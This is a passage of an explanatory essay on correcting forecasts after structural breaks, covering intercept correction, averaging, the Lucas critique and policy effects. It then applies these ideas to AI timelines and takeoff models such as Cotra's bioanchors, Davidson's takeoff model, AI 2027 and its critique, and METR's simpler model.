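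Castle and colleagues applied this to British consumer prices, starting in 2021. Two large errors in April and May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, led them to add a new trend estimated from the April error alone. The forecasts then tracked the price level until September 2023 with a root mean squared error of 0.47%, and captured the peak in annual inflation and its first eight monthly falls. Annual inflation would have fallen partly because the previous year's large price rises dropped out of the comparison. The exercise was also retrospective. A companion paper, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, attributes the Bank's errors partly to unpredictable shocks and partly to slow reactions.

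The simulations compared the new trend with the uncorrected model and with one-off and step corrections, but not with differencing, so these results don't show that modelling the break beats a robust device. A break in the trend of prices is a location shift in inflation, so a forecast that carried forward recent inflation would also have adapted quickly.

### Averaging different models

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) compared models designed for structural breaks on 60 economic series and found that none was consistently best. Modelling the break process explicitly improved forecasts in many cases, but a simple rolling window did well in many others. If the forecaster can't know which method will forecast best, one option is to average their forecasts.

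Averaging can help after a shift because models that are wrong in different ways may respond to it differently. If one model's forecasts are 2 too low and another's are 1 too high, their average is only 0.5 too low. Averaging also cancels some of the noise that the models don't share. But the biases cancel only if they have opposite signs. In the running series, long after the mean has moved to 14, the mean squared error is 5 for the old model and 1.33 for the latest value carried forward. The average of the two forecasts keeps half the old model's bias and has a mean squared error of 2.08. Without a shift, the errors are 1 for the old model, 1.33 for the latest value and 1.08 for the average. Averaging therefore adds little to the old model's error when there is no shift, but removes only part of the error that a shift causes.

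Averaging gave a similar result for the British recession. In their 2016 overview, Castle and colleagues averaged 12 methods, including corrected and uncorrected models. For annual output growth from 2008 to 2011, the average had a bias of −0.44 percentage points and a root mean squared error of 1.16, better than any uncorrected model but behind four of the corrected or differenced forecasts. For unemployment from 2009 to 2014, the average again came fifth. The uncorrected models all forecast too much growth, so their biases could not cancel out. Still, a forecaster in 2008 did not know which method would come first, and the average avoided the worst errors.

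An averaged forecast combines models with different equations. It can be used to answer a "what if?" question only if every model includes the cause that changes, and even then the models may predict different effects.

### Weighing the probability of a break

A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for each possible break and updates it as data arrive. The earlier calculation for the running series did this for a shift of 2 that happens once in 50 periods, but it assumed that any shift came with the first surprising residual. If the date is also unknown and there is at most one shift, the probability of a shift is 56% after two residuals of 2 and 91% after three. Multiplying the residual by these probabilities gives corrections of 1.13 and 1.82, up from 0.26 after the first residual. The correction grows with the evidence, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide separately whether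 a break has happened.

The result depends on the starting assumptions. A forecaster who thought that shifts happened once in 500 periods would add only 0.22 after the second residual, instead of the 1.13 that was right for the more frequent shifts. *A hybrid forecasting approach for piece-wise stationary time series* (2006) presents a method for handling an unknown shift in the mean near the forecast origin. The method chooses these assumptions to make the observed data as probable as possible, and in simulations its forecasts compared well with both uncorrected and intercept-corrected ones. But a single series with one or two past breaks contains little information about how often breaks occur, so the forecaster's judgement still matters.

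The table compares these remedies with intercept correction and differencing:

| Remedy | Data needed | Speed of adaptation | Variance cost | What remains of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | One or more recent residuals | One period, or longer with averaging | Up to double one period ahead, lower with averaging | All the equations |
| Differencing and smoothed devices | The latest few values | One period, or longer with smoothing | As for intercept correction | The slopes, but not the constants |
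| Shorter or discounted window | Enough recent data to refit every coefficient | Gradual | High for short windows, low when averaged over windows | The form of the equation, but slopes may drift |
| Indicator saturation | Enough data after the break to pass a strict test | Once an indicator is significant | Low if the type of break is right, high if it is wrong | The equation, with re-estimated slopes |
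| Monitoring, then re-estimation | A stable past record and several new periods | Slow | Very low | Everything until an alarm, then the form of the equation |
| Modelling the break | Two or three large errors and the right shape | Two or three periods | High at first | The equations, plus a term for the break |
| Averaging models | Forecasts from several different models | Immediate but partial | Low | No single model |
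| Bayesian correction | Recent residuals and assumptions about the size and frequency of breaks | Faster as evidence builds | Low if the assumptions are right | The equations, plus a weighted correction |

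## What a correction keeps of a causal model

Forecasters who correct a model instead of replacing it usually want to keep its account of causes. Here, a model's mechanistic content means the differences it predicts between scenarios, where a scenario is a set of assumed values for the causes. The OBR's estimate that the 2025 Budget would raise demand by 0.1% is one such difference. A correction keeps the mechanistic content if it leaves these differences unchanged.

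### One correction in two scenarios

Suppose that the running series also responds to a policy lever, x, which has so far stayed at 0:

y(t) = 5 + 0.5 × y(t−1) + 0.8 × x(t) + e(t)

Raising x to 1 for good raises y by 0.8 in the first period, by 1.2 in the second and eventually by 1.6. If the forecaster adds a correction c to the forecast for the next period, the two scenarios are:

without the policy: 5 + 0.5 × y(T) + c

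with the policy: 5 + 0.5 × y(T) + 0.8 + c

Subtracting one forecast from the other leaves 0.8, because the correction c cancels. It also cancels further ahead, whether it stays constant or tails off, because it adds the same amount to both forecasts. Differencing also keeps the 0.8, since it removes only the constants. Refitting may change it, just as the estimated response to interest rates in the British money equation changed when new data arrived. A rule that carries the latest value forward predicts no effect from any policy.

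### Products, thresholds and dates

Adding a constant to a model's final output leaves the difference between any two of its forecasts unchanged, whether or not the model is linear. But when effects multiply, that difference may be wrong. Suppose a model forecasts that a factory will make 10 units per worker, or 1,000 units with 100 workers, but the 100 workers actually make 800. The forecaster could subtract 200 from the total or lower the forecast output per worker to 8. Both corrections give 800 for the present workforce, but adding 20 workers raises the forecast by 200 units under the first and by 160 under the second. The first is right if a fixed loss, such as one broken machine, caused the shortfall, and the second is right if every worker has slowed down, but 100 workers would make 800 units in either case.

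Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose a river floods a town when it rises above 5 metres. A model forecasts a level of 4.2 metres, or 4.7 if engineers release water from a reservoir, so the release appears harmless. If the model's forecasts have been 0.5 metres too low, the corrected levels are 4.7 and 5.2. The correction preserves the release's predicted effect on the water level, but the corrected forecast shows the release causing a flood.

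When the output is a date, the place where the forecaster makes the correction matters. Suppose a quantity stands at 40, grows by 10 a year and has to reach 100. A policy would raise its growth to 15 a year. Three different corrections all bring the date without the policy forward by a year:

| Correction | Years to reach 100 without the policy | Years with the policy | Years saved by the policy |
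|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Take one year off the date | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Raise the starting level to 50 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Raise growth by 2 a year | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The time left until an event is the remaining distance divided by the speed, so changing either one also changes how much a policy shifts the date. AI timelines models produce dates, so correcting one raises the same problem.

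### A robust baseline plus the model's policy effect

A forecaster can also take the baseline from one source and the effect of the policy from another. *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* (Hendry and Mizon, 2001) proposes this for an economy that has just had a structural break and is about to have a change of policy. After the break, the most accurate forecasts may come from a robust device that contains no policy variable. Such a device can't anticipate a policy, even one that the government has announced and whose effects economists can partly estimate. Hendry and Mizon imagine a finance minister who sees the device's forecast, announces a major policy in response, and then learns that the forecast has not changed. The minister would rightly find this incredible, and adding the policy's estimated effect would probably improve the forecast.

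A model that forecasts badly may still estimate those effects well. Hendry and Mizon's example is a model of the tax and benefit system that accurately predicts how revenue changes with tax rates. It would still forecast revenue badly if consumer spending or inflation shifted unexpectedly, because revenue depends on them too. They therefore suggest:

combined forecast = robust forecast + (model's forecast with the policy − model's forecast without it)

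In the running series, suppose that the mean moved from 10 to 14 long ago, the old model still uses an intercept of 5, and x is about to rise from 0 to 1. The last value is 14, so the average outcome will be 7 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.8 = 14.8. With the simplest robust device, which carries the latest value forward, the forecasts are:

| Forecast | Average forecast | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
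| Old model, including the policy | 12.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Latest value carried forward | 14 | 0.8 | 1.97 |
| Average of these two | 13.4 | 1.4 | 3.04 |
| Latest value plus the model's policy effect | 14.8 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Old model with the policy and its last residual | 14.8 | 0 | 2 |

Averaging, or pooling, the two forecasts keeps half of each bias. No ordinary average can match the combined forecast, because the combination subtracts the model's forecast without the policy. Intercept correction also removes the bias and keeps the 0.8. Hendry and Mizon conclude that their combination beats pooling "and perhaps even intercept correction". In the running series, the combination's advantage over intercept correction comes entirely from a less noisy baseline, and it does not always hold. One period after the shift, the latest value lags behind the new mean, and the combined forecast has the larger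 error, 2.33 compared with 2. If the baseline came from the differenced version of the same model, the combination and intercept correction would give identical forecasts.

Adding the estimated effect can help even if the estimate is inaccurate. A device with no policy variable misses the whole effect, so, as Hendry and Mizon point out, adding the model's estimate reduces the bias if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true effect. If the true effect were 0.8, any estimate between 0 and 1.6 would do so.

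Their argument is algebraic and assumes that the model matched the economy exactly before the break, an assumption they call "very strong". They describe how the method would apply to British money holdings after the 1984 Act if the government had raised income tax, but they report no forecasts for that case. The method also assumes that effects add up, so it has the same problems with products, thresholds and dates as an additive correction.

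Recent work on monetary policy separates the forecast from the policy effect in a similar way. *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals* (Caravello, McKay and Wolf, 2026) shows that, in a broad class of linear models, a good forecast and the effects of interest rate changes are enough to work out what a different monetary policy would have done, even if the rest of the model is wrong. The forecast can come from outside the model, as long as it uses the main predictors of the outcomes.

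However, data mostly reveal the effects of short-lived rate changes, so economists still need a model to estimate the effects of lasting ones. Caravello and colleagues found that the choice of model made little difference to estimates of how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen below zero, but mattered a great deal for the inflation that began in 2021. In standard models, a central bank could have reduced that inflation with little short-run loss of output by promising higher rates later. In models where firms give little weight to the distant future when they set prices, such promises had little effect. All these models matched the evidence on short-lived changes, so that evidence could not show which was right.

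### The Lucas critique

All these methods assume that the break did not change the policy's effect. The best-known reason to doubt this is the Lucas critique (Lucas, 1976), which is based on the premise that people's response to a policy depends on what they expect of it.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas credited intercept correction with making the Wharton School's forecasts better than those of its published model. He had no objection to it for forecasting. But he took it as a sign that the model's coefficients were not fixed, and so concluded that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that the model could predict the effects of a policy. Hendry and Mizon agree that forecast accuracy is a poor test of a policy model, but they disagree with Lucas about whether a model that needs correcting can still predict a policy's effects correctly.

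One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated its effect on the assumption that firms expected the credit to be permanent, but governments often use such credits for a short time to fight a recession. Using Lucas's figures, suppose that firms pay 14% a year for capital and equipment loses 15% of its value each year. A machine costs 100, and the credit is 10%. The cost of using the machine for a year is its price plus 14%, minus the value of what remains at next year's price:

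no credit: 114 − 85 = 29

permanent credit: 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1

credit for this year only: 102.6 − 85 = 17.6

The permanent credit saves the firm 2.9 and the temporary one saves 11.4, because next year's buyers will pay the full price. Firms that expect a credit to return also delay purchases while it is absent. Lucas calculated that if the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one, switching it on has about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicts. He put the ratio at about 7 for a credit that comes and goes almost every year. These ratios assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected them to be smaller if firms adjusted more slowly.

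Intercept correction can't fix this error, because it could make the forecast of investment without the credit exactly right and still leave the predicted effect of the credit 4.5 times too small. By Hendry and Mizon's rule, this estimate is still worth adding to a forecast that ignores the credit, because it has the right sign and is about a fifth of the actual effect.

Hendry (2000), in *Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique*, replied that the location shifts behind most forecast failures don't require any change in how people respond to policy. He also doubted that people could work out the full consequences of a new policy when unexpected shifts keep happening. He thought they would do better to form their expectations using simple robust rules, which need not change when policy does.

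But Hendry's own simulation shows that responses can change without being noticed. He generated 120 observations of two variables that influenced each other, and halfway through he reversed the sign of three of the four slopes while keeping the means at zero. A standard test for changed coefficients detected this in fewer than a quarter of 1,000 runs, even at its most sensitive point. The model fitted to all the data gave effects that sometimes resembled the old regime and sometimes the new one, and some had the wrong sign. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's policy effects are right. Clements and Hendry also warn that slope changes too small to harm forecasts can still distort policy.

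### Evidence that the responses have changed

Recent residuals may contain no information about a policy's effect. In the running series, x stayed at 0, so its coefficient had no effect on the residuals. If the true coefficient had fallen from 0.8 to 0.3, the corrected forecast without the policy would still be right on average, but the forecast with the policy would be 0.5 too high. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, show that the extra error equals the change in the response times the size of the policy change. A large policy change can therefore cause a forecast failure even if no mean has shifted for any other reason.

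If the policy variable has moved before, its history can be used to test whether the equation holds when policy changes. Castle and colleagues use step indicators to find past location shifts in the policy variable, then add these indicators to the equation for the outcome. If people responded to those shifts as the equation predicts, the indicators should explain nothing more. If the indicators do explain more, the equation's coefficients probably change when policy does.

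They tried this on simulated data with 100 observations and a shift in policy after the 80th. The fitted equation implied that raising the policy variable by 1 would raise the outcome by 2, but the lasting shift in policy raised it by less. The table shows how often the test detected the discrepancy:

| Size of the policy shift, in standard deviations of its shocks | True effect 1 | True effect 1.5 | True effect 1.75 |
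|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 57% | 13% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

When nothing was wrong, the test raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. It works well when past shifts in policy were large, but it can't test a response to a policy that nobody has tried. Multiplying the indicators by the policy variable, as for the slope changes discussed earlier, can also reveal a change in the response itself. In an artificial series of 200 observations, this method found a change that lasted only about ten periods and was barely visible in a plot.

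If a model mispredicts the effects of policy changes in the same way each time, Castle and colleagues suggest adding the error that followed the last change to the forecast for the next one. Unlike ordinary intercept correction, this can be done before the new policy causes any errors, but it requires a similar policy change in the past.

Lucas's critique has mattered less in tests than his argument suggests. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) surveyed the articles that cited Lucas and found virtually no evidence that his critique mattered in real data. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2002) simulated an economy in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve had. An equation that ignored expectations remained stable enough that tests usually missed the change. Rudebusch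 notes that Lindé (2001) found significant shifts in a similar exercise, but he considers Lindé's simulated economy less realistic. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models that include expectations were less stable than simpler models that fitted the data better.

These results are reassuring about policy changes of the size the United States has seen, but Hendry's simulation shows that such tests can easily miss a changed response. The results provide little evidence about larger changes. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) shows that estimated effects avoid the critique only if we assume that private behaviour stays the same under the new policy, an assumption that is more plausible if the policy is brief.

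Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, likewise accept using estimates based on policy surprises to study modest, short-term policy changes. If an intervention were large or long, people would eventually notice that policy no longer followed the old rule and adjust. Kitagawa and Martinalli calculated the path of US interest rates that would have best stabilised the economy from 2006. That path required large surprises for several quarters in a row, and they doubted a central bank could keep surprising people for that long.

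## How AI timelines and takeoff models arrive at dates

To build an AI timelines model, modellers choose a measure of AI progress, estimate its present value and the value it must reach for a given milestone, and divide the gap by the speed of progress. The earlier example of a quantity growing from 40 to 100 is the simplest case. Real models are harder to solve because the speed changes over time, partly through research feedback, in which better AI helps researchers improve AI further.

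### Computing power as the measure

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built an early model of this kind. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her framework treats computing power as the main bottleneck, so that, as Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, a forecaster can follow a concrete quantity instead of guessing at a date. It compares two numbers for each year:

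computation needed = computation needed with 2020 algorithms / improvement in algorithms since 2020

computation affordable = computation per dollar × dollars spent on training

The milestone becomes possible when the affordable amount of computation exceeds the amount needed. Cotra gave a wide range for the amount needed with 2020 algorithms, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and projected growth in the other three quantities. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, her best-guess model gave a probability of about 46% that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2050, and her median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the model's structure held up but its growth rates were too low.

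Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added research feedback. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counted better algorithms as extra computation, which gives effective compute:

effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips count double. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add.

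Davidson measured takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, a distance of four factors of ten, but thought anything from one to eight plausible. Rising human investment alone would cover about half a factor of ten a year:

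takeoff time = 4 / 0.5 = 8 years

A fuller simulation that included bottlenecks this sum leaves out lengthened takeoff to about 12 years, and adding research feedback shortened it to about 5. If AI does half the tasks in a project, people can concentrate on the other half and get twice as much done. In general, automating a share f of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − f). The gain can be larger because AI may do its share faster than people did. Under Davidson's best guess about how much the remaining human tasks slow the rest, automating half could raise output up to eightfold.

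Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from his ranges, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework gave with the same range of training requirements.

Correcting one of the constants in Davidson's model can make takeoff slower but bring full automation sooner. This happens when the correction widens the gap in effective compute between the 20% and 100% automation milestones, while the compute needed for full automation stays fixed. Full automation comes sooner because weaker AI starts to help with research earlier.

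### Extrapolating task time horizons

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Its timelines model measures progress by task time horizon instead of computation. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per engineer.

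Their simpler method extends METR's trend. At the time, the leading public model completed tasks that take people 15 minutes with 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland thought 10 years. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Without research feedback, the central values imply these waiting times:

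| Task time horizon required | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 2.4 years | 3.7 years | 5.9 years |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 3.1 years | 6.1 years | 14.0 years |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but they give dates less than a year apart if the doublings get shorter. The assumption about whether the doublings get shorter matters more, since it can move Lifland's date by more than a decade.

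Lifland and Jurkovic then added about 4 months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about 1 month because companies have better models than they release. They also accounted for AI speeding up AI research. In Lifland's central estimate, AI multiplied the speed of algorithmic progress by about 1.1 at the start and would multiply it by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. His median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

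The second method, which Lifland trusted more, starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks. It then adds a delay for each ability that the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland allowed 3 months for handling large codebases and 6 months for working without external feedback. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 11 and 18 months respectively. FutureSearch's median date was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. They all used the same model structure, so their dates differed only because they judged its inputs differently.

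### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. In June 2025 titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the equations and the code. The main target was the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time, because its doubling times add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

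The curve therefore reaches an infinite task time horizon within 45 months from any starting value, even a nanosecond. Lifland and Jurkovic gave little reason for the 10% and did not allow for uncertainty about it.

The model also did badly when titotal ran it backwards. Its equation for research feedback implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms by only 3–30% over roughly that period.

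METR's record also had too few data points to choose between curves. It had 11, and the model had at least nine parameters. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the record closely, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves that all arguably fitted the data gave dates for the superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to 2035, or no arrival at all.

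The AI Futures team's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (AI Futures Notes, December 2025) acknowledged a coding error that exaggerated how much AI speeds up AI research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have sped up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.87, but the code used 3.06. Fixing this alone made the median date about nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. With the error fixed, the curve in which doublings get shorter matched past data much better, though the team called this luck because they had not checked it before publishing.

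The team defended the curve itself and thought they should have given it more weight. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point grow faster than a constant doubling time allows. They also argued that long tasks mostly depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over between tasks.

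These arguments support doublings that eventually get shorter, but not a steady 10% reduction from 15 minutes onwards. When Lifland compared the difficulty of lengthening hour-long and week-long tasks, his intuitive answers implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. His answers for week-long and year-long tasks implied 30%. The team found no better curve that was equally simple, so they kept a single rate for the next model.

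The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting value should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Suppose the starting horizon turns out to be 7.5 minutes instead of 15. With a constant doubling time, Lifland's date moves 4.5 months later. If doublings get shorter over time and the forecaster changes only the starting value, the date moves less than a month later. If the forecaster also lengthens the first doubling to 5 months, as the team recommends, the date moves 5 months later.

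titotal also thought people should not base decisions on a model that has neither strong theory behind it nor a test against past data. The team answered that some decisions, such as whether to start law school, depend on AI timelines whether or not anyone models them, and that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. They gave limited weight to tests against the past because the data were few and noisy. The need to make such decisions is a fair reason to publish a model, but users still have little evidence about how far to trust its dates.

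### Coding, research taste and feedback

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced the AI 2027 model. It links progress to research in a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do.
2. Coding work by people and AI, together with computing power for experiments, determines how many experiments researchers can run.
3. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much they learn from each one.
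4. What they learn makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute. Each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The model uses task time horizon only in this stage. The team extended METR's trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, to estimate how much effective compute it would take. In the second stage, AI improves in research taste until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research on AI software and keeps improving itself without people until it reaches superintelligence. The model's takeoff speed is the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence.

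The speed of the third stage depends mainly on how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more computing power. This happened in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. With his median values, each doubling took about 20% longer than the last if only taste improved, though growth in computing power also speeds up takeoff. Superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of his simulations and within three years in 43%. The team had no direct data on AI's research taste, so they inferred its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures.

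Lifland adjusted the model's results to make his own forecast. He moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also raised the probability of a takeoff within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model left out the automation of chip design and production. These adjustments are add factors like those macroeconomic forecasters use, except that Lifland applied them to the model's output. He also published the unadjusted figures, as McNees had wanted economic forecasters to do.

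### Uplift and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the team stopped relying on task time horizon alone to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave two reasons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last, and different answers give very different dates.

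They preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In this simple version of the method, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

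The threshold matters less here than it does for task time horizon. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value the full model implies, delays the forecast date by less than four months. Current uplift matters more, and the evidence on it conflicts. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4, but staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. With Kokotajlo's other values, an uplift of 1.2 puts the date in spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

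The other new anchor is the leading AI developer's revenue. The team related it to the capability of the developer's models, then guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledged they might unconsciously have picked values that confirmed their existing views. The anchors also share the rest of the model, so an error there would affect all three.

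The same update made takeoff somewhat slower because the new version allows for the time developers need to train a model with better algorithms. In the earlier version, better algorithms improved AI immediately.

### Eight parameters instead of 33

METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, leaves out task time horizon. Kwa counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and found that one of them, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The columns in the table of waiting times above differ in this assumption. Kwa doubted that anyone could measure this parameter well, because task time horizon is too poorly defined.

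His model has eight parameters and two equations:

growth in S per year = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

log(f / (1 − f)) = v × (log(C × S) − log E)

S is software efficiency, L the number of human researchers, C computing power, and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks. In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation multiplies their labour by 1 / (1 − f). The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power add to progress, and β sets how quickly software becomes harder to improve. In the second equation, v sets how fast automation rises with effective compute.

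The research feedback is weaker than it looks. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but this speeds up software progress by a factor of only about 2.5 if α is 0.2, which is within Kwa's range.

Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. If we start from 37.5% and use the middle of his range for the speed of automation, effective compute has to grow about two millionfold before AI can do 99% of them. Software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute, their product, was growing 13-fold. At that rate, reaching 99% would take roughly 5.7 years, until late 2031. Kwa's simulations put the median in 2032, mainly because in them computing power grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve.

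The date was most sensitive to β and v. Dates after 2036 required both sharply diminishing returns and slow automation. The range is narrow partly because no setting of Kwa's parameters lets progress follow the curves that spread the other model's dates over two decades. He called his parameter values educated guesses and spent about 15 hours on the exercise. He made some assumptions deliberately cautious, such as that AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. The model gives no takeoff speed because it doesn't treat research taste separately.

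### One event and few observations

These models borrow from economics. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson's model combines Cotra's framework with macroeconomic models of automation. But a macroeconomic forecaster predicts the same quantities again and again, and can compare each forecast with an outcome a few months later. An AI timelines model predicts an event that happens once, and nobody can check its date beforehand, so a correction has to go into a constant or a growth rate earlier in the calculation:

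| Model | Constants | Growth rates | Takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Computation needed with 2020 algorithms | Algorithms, computation per dollar, spending | None |
| Davidson | Effective compute needed to automate 20% and 100% of tasks | The same three, plus the effect of automation | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
| AI 2027 timelines model | Present and required task time horizon | Doubling time and how it changes | In a separate forecast |
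| AI Futures Model | Present uplift, effective compute needed for an Automated Coder | Computing power, staff, software efficiency, research taste | From Automated Coder to superintelligence |
| METR's simpler model | Share of tasks automated now, effective compute needed for half | Software efficiency, computing power, speed of automation | None |

Present values and growth rates are much easier to check than the requirements, because new data on them keep arriving, while nobody has yet built the systems the requirements describe. The record is also short. METR wanted to test its model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably impossible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

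Small errors in the growth rate shift the forecast date a lot because the forecasts extend so far ahead. By late 2025 the AI Futures team had raised their estimate of the doubling time for task time horizon from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. With Lifland's 10-year requirement and a constant doubling time, that change alone delays the forecast date by 16 to 24 months.

People also set most of the parameters partly by judgement. Fitting an economic model by least squares usually makes it unbiased at the start, but choosing parameters by judgement doesn't ensure this. An AI timelines model can therefore miss in one direction from its first day, even if the world hasn't changed.

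## Wrong parameter, real shift or changed measurement

When an AI forecast misses, the forecaster needs to know why before correcting it. The model may have had a wrong parameter from the start, AI progress may have sped up or slowed down, or evaluators may have changed their tests. All three can produce the same residual, but each calls for a different correction.

### A growth rate that was too low from the start

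The clearest case of a wrong parameter is Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, according to data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap, measured in logarithms so that the contributions add up. The two models assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, but the measured gain was about 200%, or threefold. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close to the truth, though neither model allowed for longer training runs.

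Cotra took her figure mainly from a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. That amount halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose about 68% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because researchers could optimise directly for such a narrow test but not for transformative AI, which nobody had yet trained. She wrote that she had spent less time on this parameter than on any other main part of the model. Later research showed that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, so the study understated progress at the frontier. Even the unadjusted 68% would have closed less than a third of the gap in algorithmic progress.

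The Epoch data begin in 2020, so they can't rule out that algorithms started improving faster just then. But Cotra's choice of an easy task would have biased the estimate anyway, and the errors did not start later.

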